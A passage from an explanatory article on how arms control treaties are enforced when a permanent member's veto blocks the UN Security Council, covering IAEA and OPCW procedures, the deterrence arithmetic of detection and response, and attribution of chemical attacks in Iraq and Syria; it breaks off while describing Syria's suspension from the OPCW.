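# Enforcing arms control agreements when the Security Council is blocked

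## How a veto interrupts the enforcement of arms control treaties

Under arms control treaties, states give up or limit certain weapons and usually let others check that they have done so. The main treaties with worldwide membership are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Most members comply most of the time. When a state cheats and refuses to stop, the case ultimately goes to the United Nations Security Council, whose fifteen members can impose sanctions or authorise force on behalf of all UN members.

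Five of the Security Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto any substantive decision. A state accused of a violation therefore needs the support of only one permanent member, which diplomats call its patron, to block enforcement. A permanent member that breaks a treaty can use its own veto. Any treaty on advanced AI that relied on the Council would have the same problem.

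A veto stops only part of the enforcement process, and how much it stops depends on the treaty and how far the case has progressed.

### From inspection to penalty

Lawyers distinguish verifying compliance with a treaty from enforcing it. Sur (1994), in *Disarmament and Arms Limitation Obligations*, a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute, treated verification as gathering information, analysing it, and judging whether the state has kept its obligation. The reaction to a breach follows logically from that judgement but is not part of verification. Sur also asked what use ever more intrusive inspections would be if no action followed from their conclusions.

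A case passes through about six steps. Inspectors collect evidence, such as soil samples or shipping records. An official body then decides whether the evidence shows a breach (the non-compliance finding). If a weapon was used, investigators may also have to establish who used it (attribution). The treaty body then sends the case to the Council (referral), and the Council chooses a penalty. Finally, somebody has to monitor whether other states carry out the penalty, because a ban on selling oil to a violator has little effect if tankers keep arriving.

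Iran's case shows that states with a veto in the Security Council can be outvoted when another body reports a breach, yet still be able to block the Council's response. On 12 June 2025, the 35-nation Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board did not report the breach to the Council until September 2026, fifteen months later, when it voted to do so by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Murphy thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China could veto it. Iran's mission to the agency called the resolution political and blamed the situation on American and Israeli attacks.

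Politics can shape a compliance finding before anyone casts a veto. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (International Group on Global Security, 2007) lists the accused state's allies on the Council among the factors that make it hard to judge whether a country has cheated. According to *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025), the IAEA Board deliberately left the term "non-compliance" out of its February 1993 resolution on North Korea to avoid escalation, since the term would have triggered a duty to report.

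### How a case reaches the Council

The duty to report non-compliance comes from Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy the non-compliance at once, and it "shall report the non-compliance" to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The article sets no deadline for this report, which allowed the Board to wait fifteen months in Iran's case. In a resolution on the same case, the Board recalled that Iran's failures to cooperate "constitute non-compliance" in the context of Article XII.C (IAEA, 2026).

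Chemical weapons cases begin at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its Executive Council of 41 member states can ask a state to correct a problem by a set date. If the state fails to do so, Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the Conference, in which every party has a seat, to suspend the state's rights under the treaty. Where a prohibited activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, a power it first used over Syria (OPCW, 2023). In cases "of particular gravity", it must bring the issue to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

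Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that the Executive Council can also refer a grave case directly to the United Nations. The Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of its full membership, or 28 votes. The usual explanation for this rule is that suspected violations call for quick decisions, and seeking consensus would make them easy to block. The drafters left unclear who should judge compliance. Some negotiators thought that each state should judge it for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Executive Council has this power.

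The Biological Weapons Convention provides hardly any means of dealing with a suspected breach before it reaches the Security Council. The convention has no inspectorate, and talks on a protocol to strengthen it ended in 2001 without agreement. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may lodge a complaint with the Council, together with all possible evidence, and the parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council may start. Article VII also depends on the Council, since parties must assist a party in danger only if the Council decides that a violation of the convention caused the danger. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons at any member state's request, under a 1982 General Assembly mandate, but the mandate does not cover secret production.

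The BWC Secretariat's *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004) recorded that nobody had yet invoked Article VI. Russia did so in October 2022, accusing Ukraine and the United States of violating the convention through American-funded laboratory work in Ukraine and proposing that the Council set up a commission to investigate. A formal meeting of the parties had discussed the charge that September without reaching a conclusion, though The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* reported that a large majority of the states taking part rejected it. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, described the complaint as the escalation of a decade-old disinformation campaign. Only Russia and China voted for the commission; the United States, Britain and France voted against,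 and the other ten members abstained. The proposal had too little support to pass even without a veto, but the United States could have blocked an investigation of itself even if the evidence had been good.

### What the Council can order, and who can stop it

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39), it can order measures short of force, such as trade sanctions (Article 41), or authorise force (Article 42). UN members must carry out its decisions (Article 25), and their Charter obligations override those under any other treaty (Article 103).

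Scholars dispute whether these powers extend to disarming a state against its will. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules it has accepted, and some scholars conclude that the Council cannot impose disarmament. In *Dionysian Disarmament*, Fry (2008) argues that they underrate the discretion the Charter gives the Council. He likens its coercive powers to the sword of Damocles, hanging over every state in disarmament negotiations except the permanent members. The Council's practice since 1991 supports him, though he admits that the cases are few.

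Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, including the "concurring votes of the permanent members". By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members, so a permanent member protecting another state cannot by itself keep a referral off the agenda. It can veto nearly everything after that, including a decision to investigate. The powers that sponsored the Charter insisted on a veto over investigations at San Francisco in 1945, arguing that an investigation may begin a chain of events that ends in enforcement.

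Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which gives permanent members their veto, also contains an exception that governments rarely use. A party to a dispute "shall abstain from voting", but only in decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, and in decisions on settlement through regional bodies. Sanctions and force fall under Chapter VII, where a permanent member may vote on its own case. A permanent member protecting an ally can usually say that it is not a party to the dispute. Members have also avoided the duty to abstain by calling a dispute a "situation". One of the few clear examples of compliance is from 1960, when Argentina, then an elected member, did not vote on Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Russia's biological weapons proposal of 2022 was arguably a Chapter VI matter between Russia and the United States, and both of them voted.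 Strict use of the rule could make some investigations possible, but it would not produce sanctions.

| Step | Who acts | Where one permanent member can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | IAEA or OPCW inspectors; for biological weapons, the Council, or the Secretary-General's experts if the charge is use | Only where investigators need a Council mandate |
| Non-compliance finding | IAEA Board or OPCW bodies; for biological weapons, each state for itself | Nowhere: it has one vote like any other member |
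| Attribution | Investigators with a mandate to name the culprit | Where that mandate comes from the Council |
| Referral | IAEA Board, OPCW bodies, or any party to the Biological Weapons Convention | Nowhere |
| Penalty | The Council, for sanctions binding on all states or for authority to use force | At the vote on the resolution |
| Monitoring of the penalty | A Council committee and its panel of experts | At each renewal of the panel, and inside the committee |

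### Why detection alone does not deter

Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later headed the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would not deter a potential violator unless the violator feared consequences that outweighed its gains. Governments were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé developed the point in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

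*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) gives a full account of how Iklé examined the possible consequences of a violation and found most of them weak. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because memories are short. Political and economic sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured state might drop them to pursue a policy it cared about more. Military measures could restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty, but then a violator who was caught would be no worse off than before, a bet Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Deterrence therefore required punishment that went beyond restoring the balance, and other states had to show in advance that they would bear its expense and risk.

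The core of the argument fits in one line. A violation is deterred when

p(detection) × p(response) × cost > gain

where p(response) is the chance that a response follows once the violation has come to light, and cost is what that response does to the violator. Suppose that cheating is worth 10 to a state, that a full response would cost it 20, and that inspectors catch nine violations in ten. If the chance of a response is 0.8, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4, and cheating does not pay. Now let a patron bring that chance down to 0.2. The expected cost falls to 3.6, well below the gain. Perfect inspectors, who catch every violation, would raise it only to 4.

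With these values, the chance of a response must exceed about 0.56 for the treaty to deter violations. If a response is likely (0.8), the treaty can deter them even when inspectors catch fewer than two in three. If a response is unlikely (0.2), only a much heavier penalty will work, above 55 instead of 20. Whenever p(response) × cost is smaller than the gain from a violation, no improvement in inspection can make the treaty a deterrent.

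The same arithmetic supports Iklé's doubts about restoration. If the response only takes away the gain, the violator still expects to keep 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8, so cheating is still worthwhile.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the probability that the Security Council will respond to a violation, and in any case the violator's own guess is what matters. The model also wrongly treats detection and response as independent. Doubtful evidence gives reluctant governments a reason to do nothing, and Roberts describes how disputed American charges, such as the "Yellow Rain" allegations of chemical and biological attacks in Asia, left allies distrustful of later ones. The model also omits delay and the burden on responding states. The second omission is serious because a violation on another continent may not seem worth the trouble; Roberts notes that Middle Eastern governments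 showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance. Some leaders even benefit politically at home from a confrontation. A response can also come from outside the Council, so a veto lowers p(response) only to the extent that nobody else is able and willing to act.

Roberts only partly accepts the argument that the world has acquired the enforcer it lacked when Iklé was writing. After the Cold War the Security Council became the last resort for the main treaties, a role that Roberts thinks Iklé "hardly anticipated", and in 1992 its members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace. But Roberts concluded that although the tools had multiplied, the problem had "changed hardly at all", and he called the Council's performance disappointing. He blamed Russia for frustrating American aims, China for its attachment to non-interference, and the United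 States, which was slow to pay its UN dues and had been in formal breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention for over two years because it had not passed the necessary legislation.

Later writers mostly agree with Iklé. The Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010), part of a debate on abolishing nuclear weapons, argued that even perfect verification would not solve the problem of deterring and defeating a state that chose to break the ban. In the same debate, Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, argued that abolition could not be achieved without reforming the veto.

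### Open vetoes, weaker texts and quiet obstruction

An open veto is the most visible form of blocking. A permanent member publicly votes "no" on a resolution that otherwise has enough votes to pass. Russia did this in 2017, ending the joint UN and OPCW investigation that was naming the users of chemical weapons in Syria, and again in 2024, ending the UN panel of experts on North Korea. In the model, an open veto reduces the Council's own contribution to p(response) to zero, at least for that vote. It also does the member some political harm, because the member has to defend its vote in public.

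A threatened veto leaves less of a record than one that is cast. Sponsors learn during negotiations what a permanent member will not accept and remove it from the draft. The Council still acts, but the violator faces weaker consequences. According to Mutalov, after North Korea's missile launches in July 2006, Russia and China insisted on keeping any reference to Chapter VII out of Resolution 1695 because they feared that the United States would use it as a basis for its own economic or military action. The choice of verb matters too, since states generally accept that "decides" creates an obligation, while "calls upon" usually does not. Western governments have also used veto threats to weaken resolutions. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council condemned the attack and called upon Israel to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards, but Resolution 487 contained no sanctions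 because the United States had made clear that it would not accept them.

The least visible obstruction happens after a resolution has passed. The Council usually assigns sanctions to a committee of its fifteen members, which decides by consensus. The committee adds names to blacklists, grants exemptions and takes up reports of smuggling. Any member, permanent or elected, can object to a proposal or place it on hold, often in private. The sanctions then remain legally in force while the violator switches to companies and ships that are not on the list. A count of vetoes leaves out these objections and holds, so it understates how often the permanent members protect a violator.

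### Iraq after 1991, when nobody blocked the Council

Iraq is the best test of what the Council can do when no permanent member casts a veto. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, all five permanent members voted for Resolution 687. Adopted under Chapter VII, it required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), were to find the weapons and have them removed, and severe sanctions stayed in place until they had finished. Mutalov counts this as the first time the Council took up the enforcement role that arms control treaties had assigned to it. During the Cold War, it had imposed restrictive measures on only one state building nuclear weapons, South Africa.

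For several years the permanent members backed UNSCOM in its confrontations with Baghdad, but then they split. According to Roberts, some wanted to resume the oil trade, and some concluded that Washington would keep the sanctions in place as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, whatever the inspectors found. American officials had hinted as much, which was a mistake because, under the deterrence condition, a penalty changes a state's behaviour only if compliance ends it. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded without a new authorisation from the Council, after France and Russia said they would oppose one.

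The American-led search that followed found no stockpiles. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. The enforcement campaign had therefore achieved more than even careful observers believed at the time. In 2001, for example, Roberts had treated Iraq as one of two failures that threatened the whole system. However, conditions were unusually good because Iraq had just lost a war and had no patron in 1991. Even then, the permanent members agreed for only a few years.

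## Investigating and naming a violator without the Council

The Security Council was far more lenient with Iraq before 1991. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and by 1983 its forces were using chemical weapons against Iranian troops. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans using such weapons in war but provides no inspectors. Iran complained to the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, who sent investigators on his own authority, without a Council vote.

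### Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran

Four specialists visited Iran in March 1984 and reported unanimously that aircraft had dropped chemical bombs there. Iraq opposed the mission and refused to let them enter its territory. The UN Security Council's president responded by reading out a statement, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1984), in which Council members strongly condemned the use of chemical weapons without saying who had used them and urged "both parties" to respect the laws of war.

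*Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle 2003) reproduces American documents that show how the members arrived at this wording. The United States was officially neutral but had decided that an Iranian victory would harm its interests. Its intelligence described "almost daily" Iraqi use of chemical weapons, and on 5 March 1984 it condemned Iraq publicly. Yet when Iran submitted a draft resolution against Iraq, the United States told its UN delegation to lobby for a motion of "no decision", and to abstain if that failed. British and French diplomats also asked for restraint. An Iraqi diplomat, Nizar Hamdoon, told the State Department that Iraq would prefer a presidential statement to a resolution, and that the statement should not name any country as responsible. The Council issued a statement of that kind, and the several members protecting Iraq did not need to use a veto.

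The investigators' later findings were more specific. In 1986 they confirmed that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons, and this time the Council's statement named Iraqi forces. In 1987 they reported that mustard gas had injured many civilians. The *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d’affaires* (Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations, 2002) collects these findings and the Council's reactions. The letter argues Iran's case, but the findings it quotes come from UN documents.

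In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing about 5,000 people by Iran's count. The Secretary-General sent a single medical specialist, who could confirm that his patients had been exposed to chemical weapons but could not establish who had attacked them. Iran blamed "political expediency" in the Council for the size of the mission. In Resolution 612, adopted that May, the Council merely expected "both sides" to refrain from using chemical weapons. Two months later another mission found that the attacks on Iranians had become more intense and more frequent.

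Iraq therefore kept using chemical weapons for more than two years after the Council had named its forces as the users. In terms of the deterrence condition, detection was close to certain by 1986, but Iraq had good reason to think that nobody would punish it. The Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq until it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The missions to Iran grew into a permanent procedure, the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) traces it to 1980, when the General Assembly asked for an inquiry into American charges that Soviet and allied forces had used chemical weapons in Afghanistan and Indochina. The Soviet bloc voted against the request. The accused governments then kept the investigators out, and the inquiry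 reached no conclusion.

Both superpowers at first opposed the missions to Iran as well. The Soviet Union held that only the Council could decide on investigations, while the United States hoped that Iraq would win. The scale of Iraq's attacks and the public outcry apparently changed their minds. In November 1987 the Assembly set up the Mechanism by adopting Resolution 42/37C without a vote, and the Council endorsed it the following year.

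No permanent member can veto any step of the Mechanism's process. Any UN member can trigger it by reporting an alleged attack to the Secretary-General, who decides whether the evidence justifies an investigation. The Mechanism has no standing team of inspectors. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and the Secretary-General draws a team from that list. In November 2024 the list held 638 experts for missions, 129 consultants and 92 laboratories. The team collects evidence at the site if it can, and the Secretary-General reports the results to all UN members.

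The Mechanism has other weaknesses. Investigators cannot enter a country without its government's consent. They may examine only the use of weapons, not secret production or stockpiling, and they may name a culprit only if the mission's terms allow it. The Secretary-General is also open to pressure because the Council recommends candidates for the post and a permanent member can veto a second term. Judging by Halabja, such pressure can shrink a mission even when nobody formally blocks it. More recently, some governments have proposed giving the Council a larger role in biological investigations. According to Jakob and colleagues, critics see this as an attempt to undermine the Mechanism's independence.

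Apart from the war between Iran and Iraq, Secretaries-General have used the Mechanism only three times since 1987, and never for a biological attack. A 1992 mission to Mozambique was inconclusive. The same year, Armenia requested an investigation to refute Azerbaijan's claim that Armenia had used chemical weapons, and the team found no evidence of an attack. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, points out that governments which want international inspectors to provide evidence against violators must accept that the inspectors' findings will sometimes support the accused.

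The third case was Syria in 2013. The Syrian government asked for an investigation in March, blaming rebels for an attack near Aleppo, but it did not agree to terms of access until August. The team had just reached Damascus when a sarin attack killed many hundreds of people in the suburb of Ghouta. The team confirmed the use of chemical weapons in four of the seven incidents it examined, including Ghouta, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

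### Syria and the end of the joint investigation

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn as part of a disarmament deal, which made the OPCW responsible for investigating later attacks. In 2014 the organisation set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. According to the University of Navarra's *Una cuenta pendiente*, the mission has issued 21 reports covering 74 cases.

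The Fact-Finding Mission could not name a culprit even when the evidence pointed to one. After an attack on the town of Saraqib in February 2018, its investigators found two cylinders that had held chlorine, and witnesses said a helicopter had dropped the munitions. TRT World's *Chlorine likely used in February attack in Syria's Idlib* noted that only government forces were known to fly helicopters, but the investigators did not identify the attacker.

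The Security Council had already tried to fill this gap in August 2015, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 2235. The resolution created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible". Once the Fact-Finding Mission had determined that an attack had probably taken place, the JIM would look for the perpetrator. A table by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists six attacks for which the JIM named a perpetrator. The JIM blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed around 100 people. It blamed Islamic State (ISIL) for two sulphur mustard attacks.

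At Umm Hawsh, one of the two places where the JIM blamed ISIL, investigators worked out the direction a mortar shell had come from and compared it with the positions of the armed groups. For Khan Shaykhun, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017), they examined eight scenarios, including one in which someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government.

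The JIM needed the Council to renew its mandate. On 24 October 2017, two days before the JIM's report on Khan Shaykhun was due, Russia vetoed an extension that had eleven votes in favour. Bolivia also voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia wanted to discuss the report before voting on the extension. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, replied that Russia would trust the investigators only if they cleared Syria, a remark quoted in Security Council Report's *Vote on the Syria Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2017).

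Russia kept blocking an extension of the investigators' mandate after their report appeared, although its earlier request to read the report first was not unreasonable. On 16 November it vetoed an American draft that again had eleven votes, while a Bolivian draft that Russia supported won too few to pass. The next day it vetoed a short extension that Japan had proposed to give members more time to talk, and the mandate expired at midnight.

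For the next nineteen months, no specialised international team was working to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria. The UN Human Rights Council's Commission of Inquiry on Syria was still investigating abuses of all kinds, and in 2018 it blamed government forces for chlorine attacks. The attacks on Saraqib and Douma, in February and April 2018, happened during this period.

### The OPCW acquires a mandate to name the attacker

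Western governments then took the question to a body without a veto. At a special session in June 2018, the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties instructed the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. It passed with 82 votes in favour, eleven more than the minimum, and 24 against.

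The new mandate covered both attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely and cases on which the JIM had not reported. As its legal basis, the Conference cited Article VIII of the Convention, which makes it responsible for overseeing the treaty and reviewing compliance. Russia and Syria argued that the Convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame, that a majority could not add that power without amending the treaty, and that the decision intruded on the Security Council's responsibilities. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had made a similar argument about the Council's powers.

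The objection has some force, since the Convention does not provide for a standing team to identify perpetrators. However, its verification annex requires inspectors who investigate an alleged use to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision also limits the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019, to establishing facts. The team cannot convict anyone or formally find that a state has violated the Convention. The member states decide whether a state has done so, in the Executive Council and the Conference.

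The team had issued five reports by January 2026.

| Report | Incident | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017: sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018: chlorine, 43 people killed | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015: sulphur mustard | ISIL |
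| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016: chlorine, 35 named people injured | Syrian air force |

The team picks incidents partly for their severity and partly for how much reliable information it already has, so the table cannot show what share of all chemical attacks in Syria each side carried out.

In the first report, on Ltamenah, the investigators named the unit, the 50th Brigade of the air force's 22nd Division, and the bases from which the aircraft took off. The team's leader, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, concluded that such attacks would have taken place only on orders from the higher military command, according to TRT World's *Syrian regime air force behind chemical attacks, OPCW team finds*.

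### How the investigators reached a finding at Kafr Zeita

In 2016 the opposition held Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama. Opposition fighters were advancing on Hama at the time, and the government had begun an offensive to stop them. The OPCW (2026) team concluded in its fifth report that on the evening of 1 October 2016 a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder on a cave system in a valley beside the town, about 300 metres from a hospital. The cylinder burst on impact, rolled down towards the cave entrance and released chlorine into the valley.

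Chlorine is harder for investigators to trace than sarin. A batch of sarin contains impurities and additives that can tie it to a particular producer. In early 2018, Reuters reported that laboratory tests had linked samples from Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and a third site to the stockpile that Syria had handed over for destruction. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical with thousands of lawful users, so the case rested largely on the cylinder and how it had reached the valley.

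The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, when the Fact-Finding Mission received it. The new team measured it again and commissioned two OPCW-designated laboratories and a forensic institute to run further tests on twelve samples. The chemists measured how the concentration of chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder changed with distance from the top. They looked for a marker that reactive chlorine leaves in paint, and checked the remains of the brass valve for dezincification, a form of corrosion in which brass loses zinc. The team used these results to check whether someone could have staged the scene, for example by placing an old cylinder there.

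To identify the attacker, the investigators had to link the cylinder to an aircraft and the aircraft to a chain of command. They interviewed witnesses, including spotters who warned residents of approaching aircraft, and compared the testimony with authenticated videos, satellite images, weather data and records of the fighting. They placed an Mi-8/17 helicopter over the valley between 19:00 and 19:40, traced it to the Hama airbase, and concluded that it was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit. The public version of the report leaves out the commander's name. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and it hired outside experts who had not worked on the incident before.

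The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which UN commissions of inquiry also use. It requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, but less certainty than a criminal court needs to convict, so a court would have to examine the evidence afresh. The standard suits a body that cannot compel anyone to hand over documents or testify.

Kafr Zeita was the first case in which Syria cooperated with the team. After Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave the investigators full access to the country and supplied original documents. The team also considered the old government's explanations but found no concrete information to support them. Syria's new rulers have an interest in blaming their predecessors, so their help alone does not settle who was responsible. However, the OPCW had held the cylinder for more than seven years before they took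 power.

### Remote evidence and the dispute over Douma

Syria and Russia rejected the findings throughout the war. Syria called the report on Saraqib "fabricated", and both governments accused rebels of staging attacks. Russia has continued to allege fabrication since Assad's fall. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) quotes a letter to the OPCW in which Russia predicted that Britain would destroy evidence of Western involvement in the Syrian programme and fabricate evidence of a Russian cover-up.

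Their more serious objections concerned how investigators gathered evidence. Inspectors normally collect samples themselves and keep an unbroken record of who has handled them, known as the chain of custody. In rebel-held Syria they often could not, and instead received samples from doctors, rescue workers and activists, some of whom openly supported the opposition. Even at Kafr Zeita, the OPCW did not take charge of the cylinder until six months after the attack.

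Russia's main example in its complaints was Khan Shaykhun, which the OPCW's mission did not visit. The OPCW (2017) explained that a visit would have been too dangerous and was unnecessary, because the mission only had to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. Nobody disputed that sarin was present, and the Syrian government had supplied evidence of its own. This is a good answer on use but a weaker one on attribution, where the shape of a crater can matter a lot, and the JIM did not visit the town either. The investigators' best defence is that a forger would have had to make the samples, munition remains, videos, patients' symptoms and aircraft sightings all agree.

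The dispute over Douma was more damaging because it came from inside the OPCW. The attack took place on 7 April 2018, during the government's final assault on the town, and inspectors reached the site two weeks later. They examined two yellow cylinders, one lying over a hole in a roof terrace and the other on a bed in a different building. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Engineers it consulted judged the damage consistent with cylinders falling from a height.

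In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had been in Douma, leaked. Henderson thought both cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Since rebels controlled the buildings, this would have meant that they had staged the scene. WikiLeaks later published an email in which a second inspector complained that a redacted draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence. Russia arranged an informal meeting of Council members in January 2020, where Henderson spoke by video.

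The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied that Henderson had supported the mission but was not a member of it, and that he had prepared his assessment without authorisation and with incomplete information. He added that the mission had done most of its analysis after the two inspectors' involvement ended. Arias also said that where the cylinders came from was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, so he had passed the assessment to the IIT.

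Arias's first points relied on an internal inquiry into the leak, which examined the inspectors' conduct and not their engineering. The OPCW gave a fuller technical answer only in January 2023, in the IIT's report on Douma. The team commissioned new modelling of the impacts, considered whether someone had staged the attack, and concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders. Several independent analyses now contradict Henderson's, which makes the official finding more credible than his. But by the time the report appeared, nearly four years after the leak, the doubts had spread widely. The OPCW would have done better to publish an early comparison of the competing calculations than to question an inspector's status.

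### What naming the attacker achieved

Blaming the Syrian government did not stop the chemical attacks. The JIM first did so in August 2016, for attacks in 2014 and 2015. Less than six weeks later, a helicopter attacked Kafr Zeita. Attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma followed in April 2017 and April 2018. Allegations of new attacks became rare after Douma, but it is hard to credit the investigators with the change. By then the government was winning the war, and the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian targets in response to the Douma attack.

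Delay was part of the problem, because a commander deciding whether to use chlorine had little reason to worry about a report that would come years later. The IIT's first report came out three years after the attacks on Ltamenah. Its report on the 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita came out in 2026, more than nine years later.

The findings did make it easier for others to act. After no banned weapons were found in Iraq, Ifft argued that most of the world trusts the conclusions of respected international bodies more than those of any single country. After the Ltamenah report, Western members of the OPCW could ask for penalties based on the organisation's own findings instead of American or French intelligence. AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020) describes their first attempt, in July 2020. The member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The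 EU has also sanctioned Assad-era officials and scientists over chemical weapons, and after the report on Kafr Zeita it said it was ready to consider further measures. In the deterrence model, attribution raised the chance of a response from outside the Council, but the responses did little harm to Syria's leaders compared with what they had at stake in the war.

The evidence became more useful after Assad fell. In May 2026 Syria's representative to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said the new authorities had detained 18 suspects and found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, as well as ingredients for sarin. By October Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme, the Syrian state news agency reported (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). Investigators can now compare the munitions and documents with the evidence they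 collected during the war, some of which a UN archive is preserving for future trials.

In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) argues that Syrian prosecutors should not charge any detainee with chemical weapons crimes unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. The IIT has reconstructed six government attacks, identifying the aircraft and, in some cases, the unit. Prosecutors would still have to prove what each defendant did, to a higher standard of proof than the IIT applied.

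## Penalties the OPCW and the IAEA can impose by their own vote

The member states of the OPCW and, in nuclear cases, the IAEA can take some steps to punish a violator without the Security Council's permission, and no country has a veto in either organisation. The investigators who traced chemical attacks to the Syrian air force had no power to punish Syria.

### Who votes, and how many votes it takes

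Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has one vote in the OPCW's Conference. Under Article VIII, the chairman must first seek consensus and, if that fails, defer the vote for 24 hours and keep trying. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Abstentions don't count, so a decision can pass with the support of fewer than half the members.

At least 28 of the Executive Council's 41 members must vote for a penalty, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Russia and China can block a penalty only if at least twelve other members also vote no or abstain.

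The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mostly countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a seat, elects the other 22. In practice, the five permanent members of the Security Council always sit on the Board. The Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it by a simple majority of those voting. Suspending a state's membership privileges is harder because it requires both a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds vote of the General Conference.

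Neither organisation can expel a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention rules it out explicitly, and the IAEA Statute provides only for suspension.

### How the OPCW suspended Syria

Most breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention never lead to a penalty. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations that states owed the OPCW were still missing, often because governments lacked the necessary laws or expertise. According to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023), the OPCW avoided calling such failures non-compliance and sent legal and technical help.

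Syria's case was different because it concerned the use of banned weapons. Under Article XII, the Conference could suspend Syria's rights only after it missed the Executive Council's deadline for correcting the problem.

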